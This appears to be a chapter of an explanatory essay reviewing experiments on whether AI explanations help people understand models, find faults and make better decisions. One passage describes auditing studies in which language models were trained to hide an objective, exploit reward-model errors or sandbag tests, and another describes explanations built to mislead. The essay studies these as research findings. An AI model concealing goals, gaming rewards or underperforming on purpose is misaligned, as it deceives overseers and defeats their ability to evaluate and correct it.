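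When the explanation settled the statement, 85% of people answered correctly for the picture, 68% for the chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. When it didn't, only 39% answered correctly for the counterfactual, and significantly fewer did for the other three. Guessing at random among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to over-interpret the explanations they find easiest. People did over-interpret the two easy explanations, the picture and the chart, more than the counterfactual. But ease can't be the only reason, because people also over-interpreted the model itself, which they found hard to understand. The analysis found no significant difference in over-interpretation between the model and the two easy explanations.

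People couldn't tell from their own confidence that they had inferred too much from an explanation. With the chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought the explanation showed whether the statement was true were more confident than those who saw that it didn't. With the other two explanations, the difference in confidence was not significant.

Someone who wrongly answered "true" may still have been right about the model, since most people know that a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and a reasonable model probably reflects that. Her mistake was to think that she had learned it from the chart. This does little harm as long as the model agrees with common knowledge. But if a faulty model predicted a lower risk for people with a high BMI, she could look at the same chart and find nothing wrong.

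### Higher ratings without a test

Many people find charts of SHAP values or feature importance hard to read, so adding a text that explains them might help. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people and seven explanations, including a heatmap of a faulty circuit board and a chart of a patient's risk of death. Participants saw each explanation on its own and with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The text described the purpose of the AI being explained, how to read the picture and what it showed in that case.

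With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven explanations, and they rose most among people with the least experience of such explanations. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the results were similar among those 75.

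The experiment had no objective test of understanding, such as asking participants to predict an output, say what would change it or answer a question about what a chart meant. Truss and colleagues call their outcome *perceived* understanding and acknowledge that their design can't measure people's mental models objectively. A text that teaches people to read a chart could well improve their predictions too, but the ratings would look the same if the text only made the chart seem more familiar.

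The gain in trust is also hard to interpret. In a statistical analysis, Truss and colleagues attribute 0.24 of the 0.26 points to the gain in perceived understanding. But each person gave both ratings about the same screen, so a generally better impression could have raised both. The researchers had also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its text about the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the model rejected this board.

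### When the gains are real

People were best at predicting a model when its explanation was faithful, suited the way the model worked and was either in front of them or simple enough to remember. Baer and colleagues tested people in close to ideal conditions. The heatmaps were perfect, the AI followed a single rule without exceptions, and people practised with feedback, but fewer than half of them learned to predict it well. A real credit model has more features and less faithful explanations, and the people it affects usually see one decision and get no practice.

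It takes much less to raise people's ratings of their own understanding or keep them high. Crowd workers gave themselves higher ratings after they saw SHAP values, then scored only slightly better than chance. More than a third of the people shown badly misplaced heatmaps thought they understood the AI. Fewer people in that experiment claimed to understand when the heatmaps were worse, so ratings may help a developer notice that one explanation is much worse than another. But they are a poor way to find out which users understand the model, or whether any of them do.

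Truss and colleagues could test whether their texts produce understanding by adding a step. After people read about the first circuit board, the researchers could take the text away, show them several new boards with heatmaps, and ask which ones the model would reject. A comparison group would see the same heatmaps without reading the text.

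## Do explanations help people notice that a model is faulty?

Someone can predict a model's every output without noticing that the model is faulty. Suppose the bank's old records left employment blank for many borrowers who had missed a payment and later defaulted, and a clerk filled the blanks with "self-employed". The model would learn that self-employed people with a missed payment are very likely to default, and faithful SHAP values would show employment counting against the refused woman. An officer could study these values until he predicted everyone's score correctly. To notice the fault, he would also need to know how often self-employed borrowers actually default, and to conclude that the model was wrong rather than his own idea of lending. That is unlikely, because self-employment sounds like a good reason to expect a default.

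Extra detail can also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Laypeople overlooked more of a price model's large mistakes when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed them its formula. Professionals might do better.

### Planted problems in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. Five received a set of decision trees with SHAP explanations. The other six received a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up one curve per feature. The researchers set up six problems and asked a question related to each. They counted a problem as found if the participant expressed confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests.

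| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the data gave the average age, 38, instead of the real one | 4 of 11 |
| One type of government employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data dated from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

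The last two problems make the results look better than they are, since people can suspect that data from 1994 are out of date without seeing a chart. The participants had 44 chances in total to find the other four problems, and they succeeded 11 times. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

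The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they matched SHAP's output for age, and gave the highest confidence rating. This was a sensible way to check whether the explanation was faithful, but the fault was in the data, so the data and the explanation were bound to match.

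Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct charts, so they had not ignored the content altogether. But the two groups were about equally confident in the explanations and thought the model about equally ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned suspicion, and only 18.3% of all participants rated the model's readiness as low. In the first study, some participants had trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

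Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. People who said they understood the charts also tended to read them better, with a correlation of 0.49, which made confidence more informative here than in most of the experiments on prediction. But the reading questions asked things like which feature the chart ranked third in importance, and people could answer that correctly even from a chart with the wrong names on it.

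### A cue that nobody suspects

Image models often rely on a spurious cue, something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created such a cue by training a small neural network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When they removed the animals and left the backgrounds, the network still told sky from bamboo 97% of the time. Most of the saliency maps they tried showed that it was relying on the background.

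They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw photos, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the photos' backgrounds. For a model trained on wrongly labelled photos, they were 1, 2 and 1.

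Most testers of the background model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Testers were much surer about the mislabelled model because they could see that it was getting the breeds wrong. Reliance on a spurious cue may therefore be especially hard to notice, since the model can give correct answers as long as the cue is present.

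The testers in that study could at least see the background in every photo. In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the cue harder to find. They trained neural networks to judge hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

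An engineer who suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one and check whether the map highlights it, which worked fairly well. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at X-rays that have no tag for the map to highlight. If 2% of X-rays had the tag, someone who checked 20 at random would have only a one in three chance of seeing it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly criticizes studies that show people only cases containing the fault, because this creates unrealistic expectations of how useful explanations are.

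The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In the dog task, the simplest method scored 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a network that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether her network relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

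Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated dog models in the same way as the quality testers. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The explanations included saliency maps, the training images that had most influenced an output, and concept tests, which measure how much the output depends on something a person has specified in advance, such as the tag. The table gives the median ratings.

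| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because people never clearly rejected the faulty model. This seems slightly harsh, since people with saliency maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, lower than the sound one, while people with neither explanations nor a warning gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a company from selling the model. The warning did not make people without explanations more critical of the faulty model. Only the combination of a warning and a concept test brought its rating down to 2, probably because the concept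 test let people check the suspicion the warning had raised.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common measure for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task, and argues that some may be able to reveal cues that nobody suspects. People would still have to notice those cues in the explanation and act on them. The quality testers hesitated even though their maps pointed to the background.

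### Clinicians and biased models

Medical training might make up for this, since doctors know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers defined accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

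Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and its heat maps highlighted body fat.

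| AI prediction | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. This makes the study weaker evidence that heat maps are useless than it first appears. But accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heat maps when the model was sound, so even if the gain with biased models is real, it may not come from clinicians noticing the bias.

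Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. When a heat map highlights the bones, a doctor has to work out that the model is picking up the patient's age and treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Pneumonia is common in old people, so the prediction would often look reasonable. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, too few to give them much chance of spotting a pattern. Staff at a hospital that used such a model for months would have more chances to notice the problem, but by then the hospital would have misdiagnosed some patients.

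### False hope

Two years before these results appeared, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that doctors should not expect this kind of help. They reviewed the available methods and described how failures of explanation can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Thorough testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, such as assurance that a model is safe to use. They therefore warn against making explanations a requirement for AI in clinics. Babic and colleagues make a similar argument, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. They call the false sense of understanding that such explanations give "ersatz understanding".

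The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Jabbour's clinicians could do so, but most of the harm from the faulty model remained. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also reports little benefit from saliency maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

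Some critics reply that accuracy shouldn't be the top priority, because a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. A less accurate model that doctors can interpret may therefore lead to better treatment than a more accurate one that they can't. This is a reasonable argument for models that people can read directly, but a much weaker one for heat maps, which leave the model as opaque as before.

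A stronger reply is that testing finds only the faults that show up in the test data. If the bank tested its model on records with the same wrongly filled-in employment, the model would pass. Records from another bank would probably reveal the problem, and X-rays from another hospital would reveal that a model relies on the first hospital's tag, even if nobody suspected a fault. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues' insistence on outside data. But such data may not be available, and developers can't identify the cause of a drop in accuracy from the drop alone. Once they suspect a cause, an explanation can help them check it, as the concept test did.

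Defenders can also point out that heat maps are only one kind of explanation. The same review describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of attribution. These ratings don't show whether counterfactuals would help a doctor catch a biased model.

These explanations were all meant to be faithful. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani found that a misleading explanation can persuade experts to trust a model they would otherwise have reason to reject. Suppose the bank's model relied on nationality. An explanation could present a simpler model that uses postcode and length of credit history instead. If these correlate with nationality, the simpler model could agree with almost all of the original's decisions, and a lending expert would find nothing objectionable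 in it. Agreement with a model's decisions is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, particularly if it comes from a company that wants approval for its model.

### Auditors who expect to find something

The best results come from people whose whole job is to look for a fault. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal when asked. Developers commonly train such models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers taught the language model about supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited others it had only read about.

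Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams combined several methods. They tried to provoke revealing behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many components that people can try to label. A label may suggest what to search for in the data, which may in turn suggest what to ask the model.

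The interpretability tools may not explain the three teams' success, because those teams also had the training data, which described the supposed errors at length. One failure by one team isn't enough to separate the effects of the tools and the data. All four teams also examined the same faulty model, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have "found" a hidden objective in a model without one. This gap is important given the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

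Auditors did worse in a later trial that included models without faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some language models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another team could not reliably tell them from normal models. Examining the models' answers failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Methods that examined the models' internals seemed more promising but were also unreliable. A little extra training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

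*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools on a larger scale, using 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user. The auditor was itself an AI system, so the results may not carry over to people. It did best with tools that used other language models to generate many varied questions for the model under investigation. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not make the auditor more successful, much as the quality testers did not act on their accurate maps.

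Unlike Jabbour's clinicians, the successful auditors in the first trial were specialists with days to spend on one model, could test an idea with one method and check it with another, and knew that they were looking for something wrong. No trial has varied these advantages one at a time. Adebayo and colleagues came closest when they varied the warning, which helped only people who also had a suitable tool. A loan officer with a few minutes per application and a list of SHAP values has none of these advantages. To find out whether somebody filled in its employment records wrongly, the bank should give a few specialists the records and the time to search them.

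## Do explanations improve decisions made with AI advice?

Most loan officers receive an application and a model's score, and have a few minutes to accept or overrule the score without ever auditing the model. The bank adds explanations, hoping officers will make better decisions than with the score alone.

Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people given an AI's answers and explanations were more accurate than people working alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such results, including Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In another of the eight, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with help, while the AI got 87%. When an AI is this much better than its users, anything that makes them defer to it improves their decisions,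 even if they understand nothing about it.

### When the AI is no better than the people

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that can classify a text or pick an answer but can't hold a conversation.

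| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI correct | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone correct, in a pilot study | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Who or what made the explanations | LIME or a researcher | LIME or a researcher | A researcher |

About 100 crowd workers did each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. One variant also highlighted words or phrases that supported the opposite answer, and another did so only when the AI was unsure. People learned after each case whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

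On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone got 82% right in the main study, the AI alone got 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people got 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

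This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was correct on 42 of the 50 reviews, a rise of two percentage points in people's accuracy when it was right would cancel out a fall of more than ten points when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about five percentage points better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task, so they soon learned to rely on it less.

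The law school explanations were unusual because they had nothing to do with how the model worked. No available method could explain RoBERTa's answers to such questions, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each option, using a test preparation book for the correct ones. Participants saw the argument for whichever option the AI had picked. This part of the experiment shows that a plausible argument for a wrong answer can sway people, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

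The confidence figure was also hard to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made one mistake among the 25 it was most confident about and seven among the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on its 25 most confident beer reviews and got their usual 82% right on the rest would score 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. People who saw the confidence figure achieved the same accuracy. They may have done so in some other way, and reviews that were difficult for the AI may have been difficult for people too. But to raise accuracy further, an explanation would have had to help people tell which of the AI's less confident answers were wrong.

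Participants nevertheless appreciated good explanations. For beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence found its assistance useful, compared with 70% of those who also saw highlighted phrases chosen by a researcher, which covered both sides when the AI was unsure. The figures were 49% and 65% for books, and 45% and 63% for the law school questions. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

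### Predicting income and reoffending

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, made a similar comparison with 300 crowd workers and an AI that did not show its confidence. Half predicted from census data whether somebody had a high income, and the other half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The models were conventional classifiers, a much older kind of model than today's language models. On the cases participants saw, the income model was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending model about 69%.

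The explanation was an anchor, a rule listing features that are enough to produce the prediction. It resembles an abductive explanation, except that the method finds it by search rather than proof.

When predicting income, people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people working alone, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Accuracy with and without the explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.28, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 28% of the time if explanations had no effect). When predicting reoffending, neither the AI's prediction nor the explanation detectably changed accuracy.

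Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they found no evidence that explanations made people follow the AI more often or feel more confident. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations didn't make them significantly better at telling the two apart. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than their AI, and four of those 14 also saw explanations.

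The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a real gain of three percentage points in accuracy. Each group had 50 people, and accuracy among those who predicted reoffending on their own had a standard deviation of nine points. Bansal and colleagues' comparison for beer reviews was more than twice as precise, because it had more people per group and they differed less from one another.

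Later experiments have not been consistent either. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested feature-based, example-based and combined explanations with 274 people. None improved reliance compared with unexplained advice. The two that included examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which feature-based explanations made people more likely to give up a wrong answer when the AI had the right one and did not significantly affect how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

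### Putting experiments on one scale

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which may have measured accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay. To make the results comparable, researchers often convert each one to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

They also multiply the result by a number slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. A *g* of 0.5 corresponds to a gain of about five percentage points if the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy is ten points, but only about two if it is four.

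The beer reviews show why it matters which groups are compared. The standard deviation was nine percentage points for people working alone, five for people with the AI's confidence and six for people who also saw an explanation of its answer. From these rounded figures, *g* comes out as follows:

| First group | Second group | Accuracy | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and confidence | People alone | 89% and 82% | 0.96 |
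| AI's answer, confidence and explanation | People alone | 88% and 82% | 0.78 |
| AI's answer, confidence and explanation | AI's answer and confidence | 88% and 89% | −0.18 |

Only the third row measures what the explanation added, and that difference was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The large benefit that appears in the second row is the combined effect of the AI and its explanations.

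### The first large meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of these involved generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

Roughly half of the results came from people working with an AI that explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between these results and the rest, whether they compared people using AI with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays, and more to other factors, such as how to divide the work between people and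 AI.

That advice seems premature about explanations. The experiments differed so much that sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two. Explanations may help on some tasks and hurt on others, as they did for book and beer reviews when the AI was wrong. These effects could cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to test whether the effect of explanations depends on the kind of AI.

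The results depended much more clearly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying bird photos and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81% accurate on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, knowing about birds may help someone use a bird classifier more than an explanation of how it works would.

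### The meta-analysis of generative AI

The same researchers have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier meta-analysis. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and will add new studies as they appear.

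| Comparison | Results | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI and people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI and the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Most of the experiments did not test the AI alone, so the second comparison uses less than a tenth of the results. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the two figures to 0.45 and −0.20 but does not change the conclusions. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. This can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes, but a further check found no sign of missing studies.

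The automation also adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system, from a different developer, did the same. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes it checked. This is reassuring about the numbers, but such small samples could miss occasional mistakes, and different AI systems may make the same mistakes.

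This time, explanations did seem to matter. The gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), though Vaccaro and colleagues don't say by how much. They call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of factors they examined, and treat such differences as descriptive.

The main problem with this result is probably that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from experiments without them. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was better than the people, and smaller when the participants were crowd workers. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so they can't tell how much of the difference is due to explanations. Chance is probably a smaller problem. Even if they had examined 20 factors, a strict correction would raise the p-value only to 0.04.

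To see how this could mislead, suppose that a strong AI produces a *g* of 0.8 and a weak one a *g* of 0.2, with or without explanations. If 80% of the experiments with explanations used a strong AI, their average would be (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. If only 40% of the experiments without explanations used one, their average would be (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44. The experiments with explanations would show larger gains even though the explanations contributed nothing.

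Another problem is that the meta-analysis compares people using AI with people working alone. As with the beer reviews, a large gain from an AI that explains itself may come entirely from its answers. Even if explanations do increase the gain, they may do so by making people defer more to an AI that is usually right. To settle the matter, the meta-analysis would have to collect experiments that randomly gave some people an AI's answers and others the same answers with explanations.

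The finding also provides little evidence about SHAP values or heatmaps for older models, because the researchers excluded simple predictive models. A language model's explanation is usually text, which can contain facts and arguments about the case that a heatmap can't.

### What is there to gain?

Even a well-designed experiment that finds no benefit from explanations doesn't show whether people failed to use them or the explanations contained no useful information. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose separating these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information.

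Suppose the bank looks at 100 old loans, half of which ended in default. Someone who knew only the default rate would get 50 right by guessing the same outcome every time. An ideal reasoner who saw the applications might get 80 right. The bank's officers also decided on each loan, using the model's score but no explanation, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions might get 70 right. The applications then contain enough information for ten more correct decisions than the officers' decisions do. If the ideal reasoner saw both the officers' decisions and the explanations and got 74 right, the explanations would directly supply the information for four of those ten.

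The last step is to give real officers the explanations and count how many more loans they judge correctly. If they do no better, although an ideal reasoner could have judged four more loans correctly, they have failed to use the information. A null result is much less surprising if the ideal reasoner does no better either.

In this framework, an explanation never helps an ideal reasoner who already has the application and the score. The bank's computer calculates the explanation from them, so it adds no information about the borrower. The refused woman's SHAP values, for example, follow from her two features and the model. Explanations can help only because real people don't infer everything they could from the application and the score.

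Guo and colleagues applied this to two older experiments. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine. The second was Bansal and colleagues' experiment, without the law school questions. The table shows how much adding each explanation changed accuracy when the other information stayed the same.

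| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
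| Beer reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

People are poor at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions reflected only about a fifth of the information an ideal reasoner could have used. Heatmaps and examples of similar reviews directly supplied between 26% and 39% of what people were missing, so people had much to gain from them.

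For beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. If LIME highlights the word "delicious", this is good evidence that the reviewer liked the beer, but anyone who has read the review already knows that. Guo and colleagues therefore aren't surprised that explanations didn't help much, and say their method could have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

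A large gain was still possible in principle, because people shown the AI's confidence got 11% of the beer reviews wrong. A highlight could have sent them back to a sentence they had skimmed, even though it added no information to the text. Guo and colleagues' measure counts only what an explanation supplies directly, so it leaves out this kind of help. Their estimates also depend on how they grouped similar texts. Without grouping, every review would be unique, and the ideal reasoner would appear to know all the answers. The researchers also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews, since the original data did not include them.

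### Did people misuse the explanations?

In the hotel review experiment, highlighting ten random words raised accuracy by seven points, even though those words reveal nothing about why the model reached its answer. The genuine heatmap raised accuracy by ten points, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment is not clear evidence that explanations help by telling people something new.

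One possible reason is that highlighting of any kind makes the AI seem more credible, just as the placebo explanations at the photocopier made a request seem more credible. The AI in this experiment was right 87% of the time, and people alone were right 51% of the time. If the highlighting persuaded people to copy the AI instead of relying on their own judgement in an extra 20% of cases, their accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (87 − 51) = 7.2 points, even if the highlighting gave them no understanding.

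The same increase in deference would have little effect on the beer reviews, where the AI was right 84% of the time and people were right 82% of the time. The results of the two experiments may therefore differ as much because of how good the AI was as because of how informative the explanations were. The remaining three-point difference between the genuine and the random heatmap is the best estimate of what people gained from the content of the genuine heatmap, but it is too uncertain to show that they gained anything.

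Explanations in the other experiments did affect people's decisions. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, which would not have happened if people had ignored the explanations. An explanation can apparently persuade people even when it contains almost nothing useful, so the two readings of the null results are compatible. The explanations had little to add, and people gave them too much weight.

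The first reading is enough to explain the result of Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. The anchors repeated facts about the person that were already on the screen, and participants followed the AI about as often whether or not they saw them. But nobody has calculated what an ideal reasoner could have learned from those anchors, so participants may also have overlooked something useful.

Guo and colleagues give one example of useful information going to waste, in this case by a language model. They trained two models, one of them on toxic comments, and generated descriptions of each model's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, a tool that the successful auditors in Marks and colleagues' study also had. The language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor and had to identify which of the two models it was examining. The three most important descriptions contained nearly all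 the information that an ideal reasoner could use, but they improved the auditor's accuracy by only two percentage points. Five descriptions improved it by four. Human auditors might do better or worse.

Researchers also disagree about what a useful explanation must do. Fok and Weld argue that it must let people verify the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely do. Guo and colleagues reply that this is too narrow, because information can improve a decision without showing whether the answer is correct. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of applicant would lead an officer to trust his own judgement more.

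Explanations may be most useful when people have information the model lacks, as when the refused woman shows the officer a letter about the clerical error on her record. The explanation adds no information about whether she will repay, and on its own it might not improve any decisions, but the officer can use it to see what the letter changes. In the experiments on reviews, income and reoffending, participants had essentially the same information as the model, so they had nothing extra to combine with the explanations.

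## Do explanations written by language models inform or persuade?

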